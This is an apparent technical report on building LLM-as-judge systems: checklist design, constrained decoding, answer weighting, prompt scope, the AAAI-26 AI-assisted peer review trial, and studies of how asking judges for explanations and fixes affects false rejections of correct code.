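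"Not applicable" and "cannot tell" should be separate answers. "Not applicable" means that the question's condition does not hold, as when question 4 has nothing to assess because the authors left out no test items. "Cannot tell" means that the question applies but the judge lacks the evidence to answer it. *SESSE* (2026) describes a judge that compares two replies on conditional questions and leaves "not applicable" out of the count. Counting it as "no" would lower a paper's score for having nothing to explain. The way "cannot tell" is handled should be set separately for each question, as in the RoB 2 tool for clinical trials.

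The judge can also choose either of these answers when it could have given a definite one, so a team should track how often each occurs. If half the papers get "cannot tell" on one question, either the prompt leaves out the part of the paper that contains the answer or the question is about something papers seldom report.

### A reason before the answer or after it

A model writes from left to right, so a reason can influence the answer if it comes first but can only justify it if it comes later. Zhang and colleagues tested three formats: critique then answer, answer then critique, and the answer alone. A separate model judged whether each critique supported its answer, and critiques written after the answer did so more often in seven of eight settings. Answering before the critique was also the most accurate format in five of the eight settings, though it produced more lenient answers than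 writing the critique first. The answer alone was the most repeatable.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique, the mistake can carry over into its answer. Results from Wei and colleagues are consistent with this. When a very small model, Qwen2-1.5B, scored replies directly, it agreed with GPT-4o in 40.1% of cases. Agreement fell to 36.4% when the model wrote its own analysis first, but rose to 70.3% when it read GPT-4o's analysis. Some of that rise occurred because GPT-4o supplied both the analysis and the scores used for comparison. With GPT-4o's analysis, the small model agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 58.2% of cases, still far above what it managed alone.

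Looking for faults first can also help. In *ErrEval* (2026), judges given an explicit diagnosis of errors before scoring had a 12.0% higher correlation with human ratings, in relative terms, than judges that only reasoned step by step. Across these results, an analysis helps when it is good.

In the record above, the quotation comes first, then the answer, then the reason. This order makes the judge find evidence before it answers, while keeping a long argument from influencing the answer. None of these studies tested this exact order, so a team should compare it with the alternatives on its own material. The order will probably matter less for models that reason at length before writing the record.

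A critique that agrees with its answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model can write a fluent defense of a mistake. A contradiction is more useful because it shows that at least one of the two is wrong. If a judge answers "no" to whether the authors tuned on separate data but its critique describes them doing so, the record should go to a second judge or a person.

### What it costs to force the format

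Providers can force a reply into a given format while the model is writing it. This is constrained decoding. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales the rest up so that they add to 1. If P(t) is the model's probability for an allowed token t, and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

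P′(t) = P(t) / Z

Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, "no" 0.30, and other words, such as "Well", the remaining 0.20. If only "yes" and "no" are allowed, their probabilities are divided by their sum, Z = 0.80, and rise to 0.625 and 0.375. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Constrained Decoding*. Since Z is never above 1, dividing by it never lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format allows that answer.

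A list of questions can break the last condition. Suppose the evidence is missing and the judge gives "cannot tell" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.30 and "no" 0.10. If the format allows only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" rises to 0.75. The program receives a valid answer that looks confident, with no indication that "cannot tell" was the most likely answer.

In experiments on eleven open models, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues found that enforcing an output format matched or beat free output whenever both used the same prompt and expected format. Restricting the output to possible answers, such as exactly four letters for a puzzle with a four-letter solution, improved performance by up to 17.4%. They attributed the losses in earlier studies to the prompts, which had asked the models to reason inside a JSON field instead of in ordinary text.

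*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Merely asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points in three models. The loss in accuracy from enforcing it clearly depended on the model: 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. Both results can be right, because the general argument holds the reasoning fixed, while a format that applies from the first token can change or suppress it.

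*ExtractBench* (2026) found that the enforced modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accept only some formats and can lower accuracy, and that models never produced a valid result for one form with 369 fields. A record with five fields is much smaller. A valid record can still hold wrong values, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the values separately from the format.

It is safest to let the model reason freely and enforce the format only on the final record. In tests by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, switching modes this way added fewer than 15 tokens. A team should still run a few hundred known cases with and without enforcement, because Ayyagari found that free-text replies are sometimes unreadable.

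### Combining the answers by hand

Suppose the judge answers "yes" to questions 1, 2 and 3, "not applicable" to 4 and "no" to 5, and that a paper passes with a score of at least 0.7. The weights in the last row are invented and listed in question order.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | passes |
| Equal weights, with a veto on question 5 | question 5 is "no" | goes to a person |
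| Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 | (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.56 | does not pass |

With equal weights, three good answers can outweigh a fault that makes the main result unreliable. A veto prevents this, but it also lets a single wrong answer stop a sound paper. If the judge wrongly answers "no" to question 5 for 5% of sound papers, a veto on that question stops 5% of them. If all five questions carried a veto with the same error rate, and the errors were independent, the rule would stop 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of sound papers. Vetoes should be rare, and should preferably send the paper to a person rather than reject it.

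Weights can be fitted to past cases with known labels. RocketEval feeds the answers for each request to a set of decision trees, which learns to predict scores given by people or a stronger model. It uses the judge's probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself, which is a form of weighting by confidence. It gives the trees' prediction more weight when the known scores are well spread out, and otherwise relies mostly on the plain average.

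Wei and colleagues show the weights for a request about the stresses in a pressurized cylinder. Equal weights would give each of the seven questions 0.143. After fitting, the two questions about the stresses had 0.296 and 0.272, while the one about the cylinder's inner radius had 0.069 and the one about the change in volume 0.059. A reply that gets both stresses wrong and the rest right scores 5/7, or 0.71, with equal weights and only 0.43 with the fitted ones. If it instead gets the radius and the change in volume wrong, it scores 0.71 and 0.87. (The trees do not simply add up weights, so this arithmetic is an approximation.)

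The question about volume received the lowest weight, although the user had explicitly asked for the change in volume. Fitted weights measure how much each question helps predict the known scores, so a question can get a low weight because nearly every reply passes it or nearly every reply fails it. A low weight is therefore a poor reason to ignore a serious fault that the question detects.

Fitting weights also gives uneven gains. In RocketEval, it moved Llama-3-8B's agreement with human preferences from 63.8% to 62.9% and Mistral-Nemo's from 63.2% to 64.2%. It helped the weakest judges much more when the task was to rank whole models. Lee and colleagues fitted weights on a fifth of SummEval and found no reliable gain. One small judge improved from 0.42 to 0.46, another fell from 0.43 to 0.38, and most changed little. Dawes also found equal weights hard to beat in graduate admissions. A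 new reviewer can start with equal weights and one or two vetoes, and fit weights only once it has several hundred labeled cases.

### Where a list of questions fails

A checklist measures only the qualities its questions cover. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a conversation turns to a rock concert so bad that members of the audience sued, and the reply calls it "really cool". The reply scored 0.88 out of 1 on CheckEval's questions about naturalness, and the human raters also found it natural. That score is reasonable for naturalness, but none of the questions shown asks whether the reply fits the facts, so a team using only those questions would have passed it.

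The best source of missing questions is work that passed the list but was then rejected by people. If no question covers the reason for a rejection, the list has a gap. *SESSE* automates a similar process by having the judge write new questions from collected errors.

Overlapping questions cause the opposite problem, because one fault is counted twice. Suppose the team adds a sixth question: "Does the paper give a confidence interval for its main result?" A paper that reports no variation between runs will usually fail both this and question 2. If it passes every other question, the addition lowers its score from 4/5 (0.80) to 4/6 (0.67), which is below the bar of 0.7. In CheckEval, annotators wanted to remove one or two more overlapping questions per quality, and doing so changed the results very little, but those lists had 20 to 35 questions each. A duplicate matters more in a list of five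 or six. The team can use past records to find questions that nearly always fail together, then merge them or count them as one.

The hardest problem is a criterion on which informed people differ. "Is the comparison with earlier work fair?" may have no single right answer if the rival method had less computing time but better data. If ten reviewers must choose and seven say "yes", the votes alone don't show whether seven were sure and three were sure of the opposite, or whether all ten thought either answer defensible. Testing a judge against the majority would count "no" as an error in both cases, although in the second it is a good answer. Letting the reviewers mark every answer they consider defensible distinguishes the two cases.

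People also answer such questions inconsistently. When Feng and colleagues applied their order test to human evaluators, about a third of the comparisons on complex tasks were inconsistent.

Zhang and colleagues used a test that helps find these questions. They asked the judge the same question under a strict, a neutral and a lenient instruction, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. If it changes, the wording has left part of the decision to the judge's standard of proof. A more specific question sometimes fixes this. For example, a reader can look up the answer to "Did both methods have the same computing time?" If no such question captures the point, the reviewer can record the facts on each side and leave the judgment to a person.

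## How much to put in one prompt

A team can put its whole list of questions and the whole work into one prompt, or it can send separate prompts that each ask one question about one passage. It also has to decide which problems the judge should ignore. These choices affect the number of false alarms and missed problems, as well as the cost.

### One question per call or several

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes/no checks on whether a piece of work by a language model meets a single requirement. About two thirds of the checks concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern transcripts of coding agents, which record every message, command and result and average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labeled every check separately, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled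 the rest by rechecking the evidence.

The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that the judge recognizes as met and the share of unmet requirements that it recognizes as unmet. Guessing scores 50. Peng and colleagues compared checking one requirement per call with checking several, using six models on a fifth of the benchmark. The table shows how the scores of three of those models changed when they checked several requirements per call instead of one.

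| Model | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 4 | Transcripts, 2 | Transcripts, 4 | Transcripts, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |

Batching made little consistent difference on the reports, but on the transcripts all six models lost accuracy once a call held four or five requirements. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3 on the full set of transcripts with single checks, so a loss of 31 points would leave it barely above guessing. The sizes of the losses are rough, because a fifth of the transcript checks probably includes only about 30 unmet requirements, and one changed answer among those moves the score by nearly two points. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to evidence being scattered among a transcript's commands, edits, failures and repairs.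 A batched call has to search all of that for several things at once.

For short texts, putting all the criteria in one prompt seems to be safe. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three inexpensive judges on nine sets of mostly short texts, such as learners' essays and chatbot replies, with one criterion per call and then with the whole list. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference in accuracy. The whole list did better in two of them, by about 6 points each, and single criteria did better in the other two, by about 5. Individual answers varied more than these totals suggest. The two methods disagreed on 12% to 24% of the questions, depending on the judge, while repeating an identical whole-list request changed 7% to 14% of answers.

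Peng and colleagues report no costs. In the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, single criteria required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the judges. They think this is mostly because a judge writes some text for every criterion either way. The ratio would be worse for long work. Suppose a judge writes 500 tokens per question, and a written token costs five times as much as one it reads. Five questions then cost the following, counted in tokens read:

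| Length of the work | One call | Five calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 13,500 | 17,500 | 1.3 |
| 49,400 tokens | 61,900 | 259,500 | 4.2 |

Asking each question in a separate call therefore costs the most where it helps most. Many providers charge less for an opening that several requests share, so putting the work under review first and the question last saves money. If a team puts several questions in one prompt, each question needs an identifier, and the program should reject any reply that omits or repeats one.

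A prompt can also contain too little. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The long prompt raised the share of errors that Claude Opus 4.7 caught from 36.7% to 53.3% in astrophysics and from 43.9% to 72.2% in machine learning. GPT-5.5's share hardly changed in astrophysics (60.5% to 61.3%) but rose from 63.9% to 81.1% in machine learning. With a concise version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 did better than with the long one in astrophysics (68.9%) but worse in machine learning (76.1%). Telling the judge what to look for usually helps, but the instructions don't need to be a thousand lines long. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports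 a similar effect in two weaker models, which caught 12.1% of planted errors with an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% with a prompt focused on verification.

### The whole work or one passage at a time

When a judge reads one passage per call, it searches each passage separately for faults. When it gets a whole paper in one prompt, it tends to return a handful of comments and leave many paragraphs without any. This probably explains much of the advantage of OpenAIReview, the passage-by-passage system described earlier. It caught 71.6% of planted errors, while the same model with one prompt caught 59.8%.

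A judge that sees passages separately can miss inconsistencies between them. Suppose a paper's abstract mentions 512 participants, but the groups in a table twelve pages later add up to 487. Neither passage is wrong by itself, so the judge has nothing to report. Checking every pair of passages is rarely practical, since a paper with 30 passages has 435 pairs. A running summary helps only if it keeps the number 512. A more dependable method is to have the first round of calls copy out every sample size, definition and main claim with its location, and then use one more call to check whether any entries conflict.

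A judge that sees a whole paper can still fail to connect its parts. On the machine learning papers, the capable systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested caught 71% of the planted typos and similar slips, but only 45% of a group of errors that included contradictions between methods and results. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the alterations, and many of its failures involved numbers that did not match.

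With code, the question is usually how much surrounding code to include with the proposed change. In the rating example, the prompt had too little code to show whether anything relied on `None`, but adding more does not always help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports that eight models found fewer of the issues raised by human reviewers when the prompt included structured information about the surrounding code than when it contained only the change. According to *AACR-Bench* (2026), when an automatic search fetches the wrong code, the judge reliably catches only what is visible in the change itself, such as misspellings and style violations. For the rating function, a program could look up every place that calls `mean_rating` and include just those lines.

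The benefit of context also depends on how many problems the judge may report. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), extra code improved the main score by 3.76 percentage points when the judge had to list all issues, but by only 1.16 points when it had to choose the most important one. A team that adds context should check that the answer format lets the judge report the problems it finds there.

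### Five specialized stages at AAAI-26

The largest trial of dividing a review by subject took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its submissions between August and November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one labeled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated the credits.

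The system first converted each PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because the model had misread these in early tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 then received both the PDF and the text and assessed the paper in five stages, which covered its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. Each stage also received the prompts and results of the earlier ones. GPT-5 then drafted a review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims and unclear citations, and wrote a final version. A second model looked for problems such as revealed author identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

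To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the system's final reviews with those from a single prompt, and counted how often the stage meant to check for each type of error found it.

| Stage | What it checks | Caught by a single prompt | Caught by the stage itself | Caught in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
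| Story | whether the evidence supports the main claims | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | clarity and organization | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | comparisons, data and statistics | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | equations, proofs, figures and tables | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | novelty compared with published work | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | | 43% | 61% | 64% |

In the significance row, the final review caught fewer errors than the stage itself, so the model dropped some errors when it merged its notes. Some errors in *ProReviewer*'s log were also missing from its review. A team can detect this by storing each stage's findings and comparing them with the final review.

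These figures measure only recall, because the benchmark did not count false alarms, which a system with five searches could easily produce. Some of the misses may also have been reasonable. When two people examined 35 of the planted errors, they agreed that 22 deserved a mention in a review, including only 3 of the 7 presentation errors and 3 of the 7 significance errors.

The comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the task, because the full system had more calls and more tools than the single prompt. The study by Zubeldia and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Their system, Skepthical, which has four specialist modules and uses models from three companies, caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt caught 68.9% and 76.1%. These differences are well within the margin of error.

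Skepthical did have a clear advantage on misrepresented citations in astrophysics, catching 46.7% of them, while none of the other eleven systems in the main comparison caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to fetch and read each cited paper, whereas Claude Code, a general coding agent, could fetch papers but never did, even with the long instructions. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already. A specialist is easier to justify when it adds evidence the model lacks than when it only rereads the same paper under a different heading.

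### What authors and reviewers thought of the AAAI-26 reviews

Biswas and colleagues also collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and members of the program committee. Respondents rated statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria:

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
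|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| It overemphasized minor issues | +0.38 |
| It made technical errors itself | +0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

The last three rows count against the AI reviews. The written comments also included complaints about nitpicking, excessive length and weak judgment of a paper's importance. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that looks for faults under five headings and has no firm limit on how many it reports.

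Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review changed their evaluation of the paper.

The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from a model. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors whose papers have just been rejected may rate the human reviews harshly, so the pooled averages could favor the AI reviews. The gaps were indeed larger among authors than among committee members.

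### How false alarms add up

Each specialist raises some false alarms, and these add up just as wrong answers do when any one of several questions can veto a paper. If five independent specialists each wrongly report a problem in 5% of sound papers, and one report is enough to flag a paper, together they wrongly flag 22.6% of sound papers. Ten such specialists would wrongly flag 40.1%. To keep the total at 5% with five specialists, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

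Real judges are not independent. If all five made their mistakes on the same papers, the total false alarm rate would stay at 5%, and if their mistakes never coincided it would reach 25%. Rao and Callison-Burch found strong overlap between judges given the same criteria. They compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Specialists with different questions will probably overlap less. Overlap keeps false alarms down, but it means a second judge with the same question catches fewer new faults than its own recall would suggest.

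A separate check on each finding can bring the total false-alarm rate back down. Suppose this check removes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real findings. Each specialist's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the total falls from 22.6% to 4.9%. A specialist that used to catch 70% of its faults now catches 63%. Whether the check is worth adding depends on how common faults are and how serious a missed one would be.

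### Telling the judge what to leave out

The third part of scope is the set of problems that the judge should not report. Anthropic suggests several such rules for its code-review service. A team can exclude generated files and anything its automatic tests already enforce, such as formatting. It can limit minor comments to five per review and have the summary give only a count of the rest. It can require any claim about how the code behaves to cite a file and a line. On repeat reviews, it can suppress new minor comments so that a one-line fix does not start another round of comments about style. Anthropic also advises keeping the instruction file short, because a long one dilutes the rules that matter most.

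All of this advice comes from a vendor, Anthropic, which gives no test figures for it. The complaints about minor issues at AAAI-26 make a limit on comments look sensible, but Biswas and colleagues did not test one. The evidence requirement has the most support, though that support is indirect. Skepthical uses programs to check many of the mathematical and numerical claims, and it reads the cited papers. On unaltered papers, a panel of models judged only 2.8% of its reports false in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Other features of the system may have contributed to these low rates, and the models on the panel often disagreed about which reports were false.

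An exclusion removes real problems along with false ones, but a team can easily estimate how many real ones it would lose from past reviews. Suppose a judge has produced 100 findings, 40 of them real, and 30 of the 100 concerned generated files, where only 2 were real. Excluding those files would raise precision from 40% to 54% (38 of 70) but lose two real problems. If those two were serious, the team could keep the files in scope and report only severe problems there.

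Where possible, a program rather than the judge should apply exclusions. A program can reliably remove every file whose name ends in `.lock` before it builds the prompt. A rule such as Anthropic's example about test code that "intentionally violates production rules" requires judgment, so the model will sometimes apply it wrongly. A limit on minor comments also works better when the program enforces it. The judge reports them all, the program shows the first five, and the team can still inspect the others.

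### Ruling on one warning at a time

At the narrowest scope, the judge receives a single suspected fault and decides only whether it is real. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent, which scans every change with a static analyzer, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. Developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, and most warnings are false. The researchers collected 433 warnings, 105 real and 328 false. The warnings covered division by zero (the fault in the rating example), reading past the end of a list, and using a pointer that refers to nothing.

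Four models given the narrow question in a basic prompt were right in only 40% to 55% of cases, whereas dismissing every warning would have been right in 76%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently, but adding a few worked examples brought three of the models to about 70%.

The large improvement came from better evidence. One method, LLM4SA, supplied the code surrounding the suspected fault, including the functions that call that code, and was right in 86% to 92% of cases. Another, LLM4PFA, used static analysis to work out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the fault, and the model then judged whether they could all hold at once. This method was right in 93% or 94% of cases with every model. Across all methods, a ruling took between 2 and 110 seconds and cost at most $0.12.

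With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA dismissed 94% of the false warnings and kept 88% of the real ones. Developers would have had about 112 warnings to read instead of 433, but the dismissed warnings would have included about 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues say companies expect a recall of at least 90%, so they propose that the judge replace only one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review. A judge that reviews only the analyzer's warnings also cannot find a bug that the analyzer missed. The warnings that every method misjudged tended to be in long functions, which averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditions than those in the full set.

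### Choosing a scope by experiment

The best scope for a prompt depends on the work, the model and the questions, so a team should test several on the same labeled items. It could try asking all the questions in one call, asking one question per call, or going passage by passage with a final search for contradictions. After choosing one of these, it can then test exclusions. Each test should change one thing and keep the model and its settings fixed.

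Suppose the items contain 200 known faults. Prompt A catches 120 of them and prompt B catches 135.

| | B catches it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A catches it** | 112 | 8 |
| **A misses it** | 23 | 57 |

Only the 31 faults on which the prompts differ help to choose between them. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would happen about 1% of the time, so B is probably better. A split of 60 to 45 could have given the same totals, but one at least that uneven would happen by chance about 17% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Biswas and colleagues used for their benchmark. It requires both prompts to receive the same items.

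The team also needs sound items, preferably more of them than faulty ones, because a prompt can raise recall simply by making the model report more. The team should record both the number of false alarms and their share of all reports, since the share can rise even when the number falls. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the long prompt on unaltered machine learning papers, its false alarms fell from 12 to 9, but their share rose from 9% to 13% because total reports fell from 131 to 69.

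Running each prompt twice shows how much of the difference between prompts is noise. The team can then discard every prompt that exceeds the limit on false alarms and choose the one with the highest recall from the rest, or the cheapest if several are close. The chosen prompt's score is usually a little too high because the prompt was selected for it, so the team should set aside some labeled items to test the prompt once the choice is final.

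## What asking for explanations and fixes does to error rates

Many teams ask the judge to explain any objection and propose a corrected version, because a bare "reject" leaves the developer to find the fault. Two studies of the same prompts found that these requests make judges reject more correct programs. The size of the increase varied widely between the studies, partly because they used different models and partly because some of the programs labeled correct had real defects.

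### Three prompts and five models

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave judges a written requirement and a short Python program. The shortest prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a brief reason. The longest asked for the verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The verdict came first in all three.

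The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs, three public collections of programming problems. They formed 737 pairs, each with a correct program and a buggy one for the same requirement, so the test measured both kinds of error. The paper treats "correct" as the positive result, so it calls the rejection of a correct program a "false negative". This report calls it a false rejection, because in most work on bug-finding a false negative is a missed bug.

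These are the results on HumanEval:

| Model | False rejections: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptances: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
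| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 4 fewer buggy programs but rejected 120 of the 164 correct ones, up from 43. The longest prompt raised the false rejection rate by 3.8 to 52 percentage points over the shortest in all 15 combinations of model and collection. Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect, slightly lowering false rejections for two of the models in the table.

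The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), also used GPT-4o and HumanEval with three prompts of this kind. The false-rejection rate in that paper was 47.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 89.0% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix.

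Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections:

| Main reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| The program's logic is wrong, often with no example of an input that fails | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| The program mishandles a boundary, such as using < instead of ≤ | 13.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the model had misread | 11.7% |

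Complaints about style or speed were rare. In the classification, every one of these objections was assumed to be mistaken because the programs were labeled as correct, but a later check of the labels makes that doubtful.

### Farrag's replication and the faulty labels

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with the original programs and prompts, but used six newer models as judges, mostly small, fast ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Farrag also added Java versions of the HumanEval programs.

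Before scoring anything, Farrag checked whether the labels were right. Each MBPP problem comes with three assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if the program returns the wrong answer. The released code defined the assertions inside a function but never called it, so every MBPP program that loaded "passed", including 252 buggy ones. Once Farrag ran the assertions, all the buggy programs failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones.

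The 533 MBPP pairs contained only 91 different programs labelled correct, so each appeared about six times on average. Eight of the 91 failed stronger tests, and those eight accounted for 46 of the pairs. If a judge rejected one of them because of a real defect, the rejection was counted as false for every copy. Another problem was that 28 of the MBPP programs labelled buggy differed from a working program only in their indentation, which the prompts tell the judge to ignore. If a judge followed that instruction and accepted them, its answers were counted as false acceptances.

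Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest available tests, along with those that would not compile or that the tests could not assess. This left an audited set of 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. On this set, the false-rejection rate was 10.6% for the verdict alone, 14.0% with an explanation and 16.0% with an explanation and a fix. The false-acceptance rate fell only slightly, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

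Some programs in the audited set were still wrong. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the "correct" program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Farrag then examined every supposedly correct program that a judge had rejected, looking for an input that the requirement allows and the program mishandles. In all, 79 programs that had passed the audit were defective. Many of these were Java versions that failed on very large or negative numbers. In one group of 39 newly confirmed defects, a judge had already identified 29.

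After these disputed labels were settled, the false-rejection rate was 3.7% when judges were asked for only a verdict and 5.9% when they were also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag added this comparison as a sensitivity analysis after seeing the main results, and kept the audited figures as the primary estimate. The search concentrated on rejected programs, so defective programs that every judge accepted may still count as correct, which would make the adjudicated rates slightly too low.

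| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, audited labels, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

The change in labels accounts for most of the drop from 20.3% to 5.9%, but the two studies still differ when both use the original labels. The models, their settings and the date all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to that difference. The studies agree better on the relative effect of the longest prompt, which multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in the original and by 1.37 in the replication under the same scoring.

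Between the shortest and the longest prompt on the audited set, 158 verdicts on programs labelled correct changed from yes to no, and 22 changed from no to yes. By a rough count based on the adjudication, two thirds of the net increase in rejections fell on programs that were actually defective. The longer prompt therefore wrongly rejected more programs, but it also caught more defective ones, which the labels had counted as errors.

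The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. On the audited set, the false rejection rate with the longest prompt ranged from 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Stronger models also seemed less sensitive to the prompt. The increase was 7.8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but 1.9 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5.

### What the extra false alarms buy

When the judge is right, the longer reply can save a developer work. In one of Farrag's cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the call `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showed that every later call would repeat the same numbers. Its fix made the remainder the second argument, and the corrected function passed the tests.

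Farrag ran the fixes proposed in 3,643 correct rejections of buggy programs, and 93.1% passed the task's tests. Where the strongest test suites were available, 85.1% passed. Models that graded the explanations judged that 99.5% identified the planted bug, although no person checked those grades. Jin and Chen had reported that explanations named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases. But they compared each explanation with a fixed list of bug types, and a judge can point to the right line without using the list's name for the mistake.

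Suppose that developers submit 100 programs and 10 of them are buggy. At the adjudicated rates, the judge wrongly rejects 3.7% of the 90 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 5.9% with the longest:

| Per 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Precision | 75% | 65% |
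| Explanations that identify the bug | – | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | – | 9.2 |

The longer prompt gives the team about nine working fixes but adds two false alarms, or 4.9 at the audited rates. This trade-off gets worse as bugs become rarer. If only 1 program in 100 is buggy, the longer prompt still adds about two false alarms but yields at most one working fix.

A judge's fix can break a correct program. After Farrag removed the programs with real defects, 121 proposed fixes to correct programs remained, and 35 of them (28.9%) failed the tests or did not run. Teams should therefore test every fix a judge proposes before applying it.

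### Using the fix to check the verdict

Jin and Chen turned the proposed fix into a test of the judge's own objection. Their fix-guided filter runs only when the judge rejects a program and supplies a fix. A model first writes extra test inputs that respect the requirement. The filter then runs the reviewed program and the fix on those inputs and on the benchmark's tests, and compares the results:

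| Reviewed program | Judge's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to "accept" |
| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to "accept" |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keeps the rejection |

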